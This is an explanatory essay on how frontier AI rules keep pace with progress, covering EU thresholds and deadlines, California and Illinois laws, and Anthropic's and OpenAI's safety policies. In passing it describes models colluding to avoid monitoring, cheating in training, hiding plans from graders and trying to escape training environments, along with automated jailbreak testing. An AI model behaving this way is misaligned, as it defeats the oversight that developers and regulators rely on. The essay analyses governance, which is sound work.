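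The EU and California each have about half of this arrangement for their compute thresholds. In the EU, the Commission's research centre has worked on how to classify models, and in November the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission can act on this evidence but has no deadline for doing so. California sets a yearly deadline, but for a department that has no power to act.

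Kolt and colleagues examined how four prominent AI frameworks can change: the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order, China's interim rules on generative AI, and a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST. All four could be adapted in some way, but none specified what kind of information should prompt a change. For example, it was unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list or removing one.

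Kolt and colleagues do not necessarily see an open-ended standard for changing a threshold as a defect. They study AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and small changes can have large and unexpected effects. A detailed list of triggers would probably omit the development that turned out to matter, while a regulator with an open-ended standard could still respond to it. A drafter in 2023 listing reasons to lower a compute threshold might well have thought of better algorithms but not of reasoning models.

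The history of the EU threshold shows the drawback of not specifying when it must be reviewed. "When necessary" lets the Commission respond to anything, but also lets it wait as long as it likes, because no particular finding would establish that a change was necessary. A drafter could prevent some of this delay by specifying what evidence requires a decision, but not what the decision should be. For example, if a model trained with less than a tenth of the threshold compute matched most models above the threshold on agreed tests, the Commission could have three months to change the number or publish its reasons for keeping it. It could still act on evidence that nobody had foreseen.

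A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators to revisit an outdated number, because the rule expires unless they renew it. But they may fail to renew a rule that is still needed. In July 2023 the US Congress let the authority for a chemical plant security programme expire, and federal inspectors lost the power to check sites that hold dangerous chemicals. A safety rule for AI could lapse the same way during an unrelated political dispute. The EU chose the opposite default for its delegated acts. The Commission's power to adopt them lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

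### The EU dates that moved

The EU also set fixed dates in advance, and by 2026 it had to decide whether to keep some of them. The AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan and AI in products such as medical devices. These duties mostly concern present-day uses rather than frontier models, but they are a good test of whether a legislature in 2024 could reliably predict what would be ready by 2026.

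Companies had expected to rely on harmonised standards, which translate the law's general requirements into specific technical ones. A company that follows them can presume that it complies. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but they were late. Its proposal to amend the Act also reported a lack of guidance and delays in naming the national authorities and the bodies that would assess products. The Act required guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Commission published a draft on 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the first duties were due to apply.

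In 2025, business leaders asked for a two-year "clock-stop". The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave them part of it. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
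| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The EU kept the original date for the duties on general-purpose models, although the business leaders had wanted a delay there too. Its code of practice, which explained in reasonable detail how to comply with those duties, was a couple of months late but came out shortly before they took effect. The EU postponed only the duties that still lacked such guidance, so lobbying alone does not explain which dates changed.

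The original dates bound companies but put little pressure on the people whose work the companies were waiting for, and a standards body that finished late faced no penalty. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance work more than a year early, while those that had counted on a delay saved money. Companies may therefore take the next set of dates less seriously.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that launches a recruitment tool during the Omnibus's 16-month delay may therefore never have to meet them if it keeps the design largely unchanged.

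The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case it never did. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and made the final dates the fixed start dates. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

A conditional date would have protected companies from having to comply without standards, but they would not have known when to be ready. It would also have given them a reason to delay the standards, which their own experts help to write. The fixed dates avoid these problems but again assume that the standards will be finished in time. The Commission seems to be preparing earlier this time. In November it published a draft template for one of the assessments due in December 2027, more than a year ahead.

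Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. She thinks the high-risk requirements are too demanding in themselves, and would have used the amendment to reduce them.

The EU changed these dates through its full legislative procedure in about eight months, but it left the compute threshold alone for much longer, even though the Commission could have changed it through a simpler procedure, a delegated act. Whether a rule gets changed evidently depends more on having a reason to change it than on how easy the procedure is. Thousands of companies complained about a deadline they could not meet, whereas hardly anyone has to do anything differently on a particular day when a threshold slowly loses its connection with risk.

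### Certainty and flexibility

A stable number lets developers plan. They reserve computing capacity for a large training run long in advance, and a threshold lowered midway could impose duties they had not prepared for. Even the companies that asked for the clock-stop complained about uncertainty. A stable number is also harder to manipulate. A government that wants an exemption for a national company has little to gain from lobbying over a number that only a new law can change. By contrast, the Commission's power to amend the EU threshold immediately attracted requests from France and Germany.

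The case for flexibility rests on the harm a delay can cause. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which each week of waiting multiplies the eventual harm, while the downsides of acting early only add up week by week. Where a danger could spread like that, they think regulators should act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from safety tests. Their argument is weaker where harm would grow slowly or stay within one company's systems, and they accept that the approach still has to be worked out for specific settings.

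A compute threshold that is too low creates extra paperwork for some harmless models, which can be a real burden for a small developer, while one that is too high may let a dangerous model escape the rules altogether. This favours a low threshold with an easy route to an exemption, as in the EU, where developers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. But a regulator with limited staff may then spend its time reviewing requests for exemptions.

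Ball would avoid much of the problem by regulating frontier companies instead of individual models, which change almost weekly. The rules would then cover everything a company builds, including models it uses only internally. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of thresholds based on a company's general size. Some leading AI developers have few employees, and a large firm in another industry might be covered because of a minor experiment. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, which excludes such experiments but also excludes well-funded laboratories with no sales.

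Some laws make changes to their thresholds predictable. In the United States, companies must notify the government of a merger above a certain value, and the Federal Trade Commission adjusts that value every year in line with the size of the economy. The adjustment requires no new law, and companies know roughly what to expect. A legislature could similarly let a compute threshold rise each year with the average compute of, say, the ten largest known training runs, and announce each figure a year before it applies. That would keep the number of covered models manageable without requiring anyone to forecast AI progress. But it would exempt more and more models that were once considered dangerous enough to regulate, so a regulator would still need the power to cover individual models below the threshold.

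## Legal duties that follow the state of the art

A compute threshold becomes outdated because a legislature has to set it long before knowing which models it will cover. A legislature can instead require developers to keep up with the best methods available, a duty that changes without an amendment. Suppose a law requires filters against biological weapons requests to be as good as any in use. As soon as one developer builds a better filter, all the others must match it, and the drafters never have to know how it works. But somebody still has to judge which methods are best, and the duty may require nothing where nobody has developed a method.

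### Rules and principles

Legal scholars call a requirement a rule if it prescribes specific behaviour, and a principle if it states an aim and leaves people to work out how to meet it. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while an order to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this example when it discusses which kind of requirement suits frontier AI.

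Drivers know in advance whether they will break a speed limit, and a camera can catch them if they do, but 70 miles per hour may be far too fast in fog. A principle that requires driving at a reasonable speed covers fog even if its author never thought of it, though a driver may not learn what counts as reasonable until a court decides. Rules for a fast-changing technology also need frequent updating, and a company can obey their wording while defeating their purpose, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests than on the road. Principles last longer and give companies a reason to invent better methods, but they cost more to enforce because the regulator has to weigh each case.

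Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and moving towards rules as good practices emerge. They would already set rules for some things, such as which categories of information developers must report. For safeguards against misuse, they would keep even voluntary standards abstract, because the techniques change quickly. For example, a standards body could specify how well a model must resist jailbreaks and leave the method to the developer.

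US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules, but from the 1990s the regulator relied more on principles because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. However, nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies.

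The recommendation therefore depends on regulators being able to judge safety measures they could not have designed. Schuett and colleagues think this is much easier than writing detailed rules, and they would let regulators hire outside experts where they lack knowledge. That seems plausible for a filter that testers can attack, but it is less clear for a broad judgement, such as Anthropic's disputed claim that the risk from automated research was very low. If a regulator cannot judge such claims, a principle leaves the developer to judge its own compliance.

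### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act states its duties for the most advanced general-purpose models in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives detailed ways of meeting them, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until European standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. A developer that prefers another method must show that the method also satisfies the Act.

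The chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. If five developers' safeguards stopped 60, 70, 70, 80 and 95 percent of the same attacks, best practice might mean stopping about 70 or 80 percent, because most of the industry accepts a method that good. The state of the art would be 95 percent, and it would rise when somebody did better.

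Best practice depends on what developers accept, so it can fall if they abandon a safeguard together. The state of the art should be harder to lower, because a technique still exists after companies stop using it.

Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, work out how a model could cause harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. Their safety frameworks must also be state of the art. The wording is looser for safeguards, which must be "appropriate". An introductory recital adds that this will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

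Each signatory sets its own risk tiers and decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. It has to justify its criteria, include a safety margin, and go ahead with the model only if the risk meets those criteria. But every signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. The Code requires more on manipulation than OpenAI had chosen to do in its 2025 framework, which did not track it as a separate category.

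The Code is more specific about security. Developers choose which attackers to protect against, but must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This is roughly the attacker in RAND's SL3. Developers may replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective.

A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment must consider how the signatory expects to develop and use its models over the following year. For each model, the signatory also writes a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. The AI Office can check whether a condition has occurred, and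 the signatory cannot easily dismiss a condition it named in advance.

The Code also needs updating, since its procedures and list of dangers are fixed text. The independent experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency changes in very rare cases. They also wanted a foresight unit in the AI Office, because nobody there was responsible for following the frontier of AI development. A regulator that doesn't follow the frontier will struggle to identify the state of the art.

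### The duty to forecast

Measure 1.1 of the Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They must give a separate estimate for each risk that has tiers, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The framework must also outline which safeguards each tier will require. A company that expects to reach a tier in nine months but needs eighteen to build the safeguards has to report both timelines to the regulator.

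The duty suits the limits of forecasting fairly well, because the estimate covers only the next tier and the company has to keep it up to date. But a company has some reason to give a late date. The Code requires it to act before it continues if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, and an early date would make that duty harder to avoid. The Code also sets no specific penalty for a date that turns out wrong.

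Signatories may draw on forecasts they produce together with other developers, and in March 2026 the Commission's taskforce of signatories took up the idea of pooling their estimates. Pooling may improve accuracy only slightly, because the companies study the same benchmarks and trends and are therefore likely to make similar errors. Suppose five companies each have a typical error of six months. Their average forecast would have a typical error of about 2.7 months if their errors were independent, but about 5.5 months if the correlation between their errors were 0.8.

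Pooling could also let a small developer use the shared forecast instead of producing its own, and let the AI Office ask a company why its date was much later than everyone else's. Forecasts can draw on information about real-world use as well, which the Code already requires signatories to use their best efforts to gather for this purpose. At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office discussed how this information could supplement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

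The AI Office receives each framework unredacted, but companies publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The forecasts appear to have stayed private so far, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they were accurate.

### Keeping to a framework the company wrote

California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own requirements, then makes them binding. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models internally. The legislature did not have to define a good threshold, and companies can adopt better methods without asking permission.

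The statute sets no minimum for most of these subjects. A prosecutor could easily show that a company had broken a promise to stop training at a particular test score, but not that it had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures". The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove the commitments that would be most useful to the public.

A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, but it would have to explain the change publicly. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying. These duties have some value, as Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's staff and their published safeguards report suggests, but they do not preserve the pledge.

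Companies may also keep their most demanding promises outside the document they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's legal compliance framework is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's halt clause. A court might have to decide whether SB 53 makes that clause binding too.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refers to the state of the art only indirectly. Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the statute does not say which of these they must adopt. The Legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not turn that finding into a general duty of care.

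### Auditors and private regulators

Illinois copied much of California's approach and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires an audit every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and a summary.

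The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are low enough or the safeguards strong enough, so a developer could receive a clean report for faithfully following a weak framework. Outsiders would still learn whether the developer had followed its framework.

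Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that the trade group CCIA objects that no credible independent audit ecosystem exists yet. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but barely exist for frontier AI. Legislators gave the profession until 2028 to develop, much as the EU once assumed that its technical standards would be ready by 2026. If auditors are not ready by then, Illinois may have to choose between weak audits and a delay.

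SB 813 and AB 1405 became law in California in September 2026. Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, AI auditors would have to enrol with a state agency, and the public would have a way to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, but later drafts changed that arrangement.

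Under Ball's similar 2025 proposal for private governance, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers that broke the standards could lose this protection, and the commission could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

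The private bodies could revise their standards much faster than a legislature, and pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. But if developers can choose between them, a lenient body may attract more members. The threat of losing its licence discourages leniency only if the commission can recognise a lenient standard, so Ball's approach still needs some expertise in government. The protection from lawsuits might also leave someone harmed by a misused model unable to recover damages from a developer that followed a standard that turned out to be inadequate.

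Press reports in September 2026 described plans for an industry standards body. Its work could quickly matter legally, because California and Illinois both require developers to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices. A common standard would give auditors something to measure against and make it harder for one company to claim that its weaker method is normal. It would also let the companies jointly influence which omissions they can be blamed for.

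### A danger nobody guards against

Suppose that many copies of a model, each working on a separate task, begin to help one another avoid monitoring, and that no developer has a test for this or a safeguard against it. A law that required developers to follow best practice would then require nothing of them about this behavior. A duty to follow the state of the art might require slightly more if an academic group had published a promising test, but otherwise it would also require nothing.

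The EU's Code does better because some of its duties do not depend on what anyone else does. Its list of possible sources of risk includes models "colluding" with other AI systems, so signatories must consider this. Collusion to avoid monitoring could fall under loss of control, for which every signatory must define measurable tiers. Signatories must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable after allowing for the weakness of their tests.

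The rules depend mostly on that last duty, but the company itself decides how to apply it. Without an established test, the company may treat the absence of bad results as evidence of safety. In California, it could perhaps comply by describing a minimal approach to the problem and then following it.

Courts have sometimes required companies to take more care than is customary in their industry. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned them to shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few owners supplied one. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The same reasoning could apply to an AI safeguard that researchers have developed and companies have ignored. Radios were cheap and already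 on sale, however, so the case helps less where no safeguard exists.

German nuclear law went further by requiring precautions that reflected the state of science and technology. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this to mean that if a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet provide it, the authorities must refuse the licence. On that interpretation, a duty that follows knowledge becomes a halt clause whenever a danger is known but cannot yet be prevented.

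The AI Act has no licensing stage, so no official could refuse in this way. The German approach also works only if scientists can say which precautions are necessary, and for many AI risks they disagree. A drafter could still set the default in advance. If a developer had no accepted test for a named danger, it would have to restrict the model until an outside reviewer had examined its substitute test.

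### Vagueness and enforcement

A developer that must use "state-of-the-art" methods cannot be sure what a regulator will accept. Even the required contents of a framework are open to interpretation. When METR (2025) published a template for signatories, it had to decide how much detail the Code's "high-level description" of safeguards called for. Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers can cope with such uncertainty because they are few and rich. The Code's chairs also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic risk duties. Schuett and colleagues' argument is weaker for smaller companies, which the duties will reach as more models pass the EU's compute threshold.

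Vagueness also makes enforcement harder. To show that a company's tests fell short of the state of the art, the AI Office may have to establish what the state of the art was several months earlier, when much of the best work was secret and inside other companies. The Code helps by requiring signatories to record why they chose a particular method and to provide that record on request. The company then has to defend the reason it gave at the time, which is easier to test than an explanation written after an accident.

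The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December no fine or recall under these rules appears to have become public. Four months is a short time for a first case, and the AI Office may have made requests privately. It is still unknown whether "state of the art" would survive a determined legal challenge from a developer.

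How often the AI Office tries may depend on its staffing. The Code's chairs supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and wanted the Commission to recruit much faster and pay technical experts considerably more. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $3 million per violation according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. For them, a critical audit report that customers, insurers and courts can read may matter more than the penalty.

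## Planning one step ahead

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards short-range planning. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. It considered lists of controls for future levels too rigid, so it now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe safeguards it already has.

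### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It promises fairly little more for the next level, which covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic would extend the same protections to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them early. It recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 security at that level, but does not promise to do so itself.

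Anthropic's more ambitious plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls these "not hard commitments" but goals against which the company will openly grade itself. The company sometimes states how likely it thinks it is to meet a goal. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had "moderate confidence" that it could automate the search for jailbreaks, since it had a technical approach in mind but the work was still research.

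Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, discusses whether it has crossed a threshold, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. It must also list any Roadmap goals it missed and any noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described last time. If it finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

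Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. The February threshold for new weapons described a model that could help a moderately resourced team with expert support cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. In May Anthropic lowered the required damage to a level comparable to Covid-19 or worse, and changed the test to whether a model can substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists. That wording is easier to apply because evaluators can ask what such a specialist contributes. But on 24 November Anthropic's Roadmap still used the February wording, so the company had two public descriptions of the same danger.

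In July Anthropic narrowed access to its unredacted Risk Reports. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. Now at least 200 employees must receive them, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but the change also means fewer people could notice a mistake.

### The first grades

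By 19 October Anthropic had graded or changed several of its goals.

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an entry of 8 July |
| Check more systematically that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
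| Find jailbreaks automatically, at least as well as bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of cyberattacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record all critical AI development work centrally and have AI check the records | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

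The jailbreak goal has the clearest evidence. Anthropic compared its automated system with people who had tried to get past its biological weapons filters for a reward. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of filters, or 24 cases. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks to months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and planned to publish a fuller account, but the numbers are at least specific enough for an outsider to question.

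It was harder to set a goal for Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data and rewards against the document, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. This may mean the training was sound or the check was weak. The company also admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal while it considers a replacement. That left the Roadmap with no dated alignment goal, even though several of the year's worst incidents involved models that did things their developers had not authorised.

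No entry up to October records a goal as simply missed. Anthropic did a lot of the work, but it could also postpone, reword or retire a goal. It said it postponed the secure research environment so that staff could work on the long list of security improvements first. That explanation is reasonable, and Karnofsky had complained that the earlier policy drew attention away from this kind of work. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot meet it, but readers have to rely on its account of why a goal changed.

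### Reviews before training and release

OpenAI ties its new checks to events rather than dates. Its September guidelines require documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and connects them with the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI would require a safety case earlier, during training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability and make the argument less rigorous than one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

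The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical side of the guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that reward a model for cheating, and penalise it when it tries to exploit its test environment. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which training cannot go ahead. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, so that investigators can trust the records after an incident.

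Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This would help if the person on call were asleep, but only if the monitoring system had raised the alert.

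The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The safety reviews OpenAI described in November cover the later moves to internal use and then to release. During research, OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees or customers use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, and OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding system.

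Reviews tied to events keep up better than scheduled ones when development speeds up. If OpenAI trained twice as many models in a year, it would have to write twice as many safety cases. Anthropic could still wait six months between Risk Reports, and models' time horizons would grow 2.8-fold in that time if they doubled every four months. Its 30-day rule for riskier internal models covers part of that gap.

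In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubted that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully implemented them. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the industry-wide limits OpenAI's leaders proposed in November could also change as safeguards improve. The proposal built on a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki asked developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before models cross each threshold.

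### Why a short range helps

A company can use its current models to test a requirement for its next one. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from their training environments, reach the internet, or contact agents they should be isolated from. In 2023 it could have required its training environments to contain any future model, but it could not have tested that requirement against the models of 2026. Tests on current models can miss a weakness that the next model will find, but they are better evidence than a prediction about how a model several generations away will behave.

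Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 supports this approach. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the ASL-3 safeguards it was building, and the safeguards it launched in May 2025 closely resembled that description. It never described its ASL-4 safeguards in detail. This is partly because stopping state hackers is much harder than filtering requests about weapons, but the engineers working on ASL-3 also had a much better idea of the model they were preparing for.

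A company that plans in short steps can also correct its mistakes sooner. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, cut off from the internet, would be practical within one or two years, but it kept working on the prototype. By October it had tried running parts of its work in isolated environments to learn how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run some of its models that way soon. If it had based a three-year plan on its May estimate, it might have dropped a useful security measure.

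Karnofsky made a related argument in his December 2024 sketch of tripwire capabilities. He favoured releasing early versions of risk-management practices and improving them over time. Waiting for better research might produce a better first version, but models would keep advancing and the practices might arrive too late. An early version also gives other people something specific to criticise, as his own tripwires did. This works as long as the mistakes in early versions are survivable and someone improves the practices.

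### Self-grading and gradual drift

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own requirements and mostly decide whether they have met them. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected to this before either company adopted its current approach. They argue that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", because the public bears the risks, and that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds and oversee them.

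Companies can be candid when they grade themselves. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late and some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. But it responded to the delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible, and an outside regulator might have agreed. Even so, a company that can rewrite a rule it has broken will tend to decide that the rule was the problem.

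Anthropic's policy provides for some useful outside checks. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good. The policy requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request such a review at its discretion. The expert reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

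Short steps can also hide a large change. Suppose each new model is 10 percent riskier than the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after eight of them the risk has more than doubled. Chris Painter worried about this kind of gradual rise.

Anthropic has partly guarded against this by requiring its Risk Reports to assess the total remaining risk, not just the difference from the previous model. Under its rule for extra analyses between reports, it also compares a new model with models whose risks it has already analysed in public, so a series of small unexamined improvements would eventually add up to a significant one and require an analysis. However, the policy sets no numerical limit on total risk. Each report can accept slightly more than the last if Anthropic explains why the benefits are worth it.

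### When the work has to start

Some safeguards take longer to build than the time between one capability level and the next. To have a safeguard ready, a developer must start work at least its full lead time before the earliest date a model could plausibly cross the threshold. If a model could cross in as little as ten months and the safeguard takes six months to build, the developer must start within four months.

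A threshold at ten times the current time horizon would be about 3.3 doublings away, because 2^3.3 is roughly 10. The table shows how long that would take at three doubling times: METR's estimate for the period since 2024, the four months that several recent estimates suggest, and roughly the average since 2019.

| Doubling time | Time until the threshold | Latest start for a 6-month safeguard | Latest start for a 24-month safeguard |
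|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | In 4 months | 14 months ago |
| 4 months | 13 months | In 7 months | 11 months ago |
| 7 months | 23 months | In 17 months | 1 month ago |

The 24-month safeguard is already late in every case, so a better forecast would not help. For the 6-month safeguard, the forecast matters a great deal. A cautious developer would start within four months. If progress were then slow, the safeguard would be ready more than 13 months early, and the developer would have spent money sooner than it needed to. If the developer waited 17 months and progress were fast, people could use the model for more than 13 months without the safeguard, unless the developer held the model back. For a dangerous capability, starting too late is usually much worse than starting too early.

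Even the four months may be an overestimate. A developer that reconsiders its plans only in a report every six months could miss the starting date. Lead times are also estimates, and engineering projects often run late.

Planning only for the next level works if every important safeguard can be finished in the time it takes to reach that level. If each tenfold rise counts as one level, work on the 24-month safeguard has to begin about two and a half levels ahead at the fastest pace and about one level ahead at the slowest. The developer can start with the slowest parts, such as research, buildings or hiring, and specify the rest when it knows more about the model.

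Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then, but its main security goal is not due until 1 July 2027. The Roadmap already listed that goal, with the same date, in May 2026, so Anthropic was allowing at least 14 months for the work. To finish by 1 January 2027 with the same amount of time, it would have had to start by about November 2025, before the Roadmap existed.

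Anthropic may even have reached the threshold earlier. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The article is AI-written and lists only the newspaper's headline and introduction as its source for this claim, so it is weak evidence. If the report concerned automated research, Anthropic reached the threshold more than seven months before its main security goal is due.

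When a safeguard is late, a company can continue without it or wait. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), engineers had to move the paused tasks to better-protected environments, and gave priority to safety research. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research. It could have avoided some of these by upgrading the environments earlier, but would have had to do so before it knew how capable Astra would be.

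### How flood planners choose a decision point

Flood planners have to make the same calculation over decades. A new barrier takes many years to build, and nobody knows exactly how fast the sea will rise. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, sets out a method for such cases and illustrates it with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

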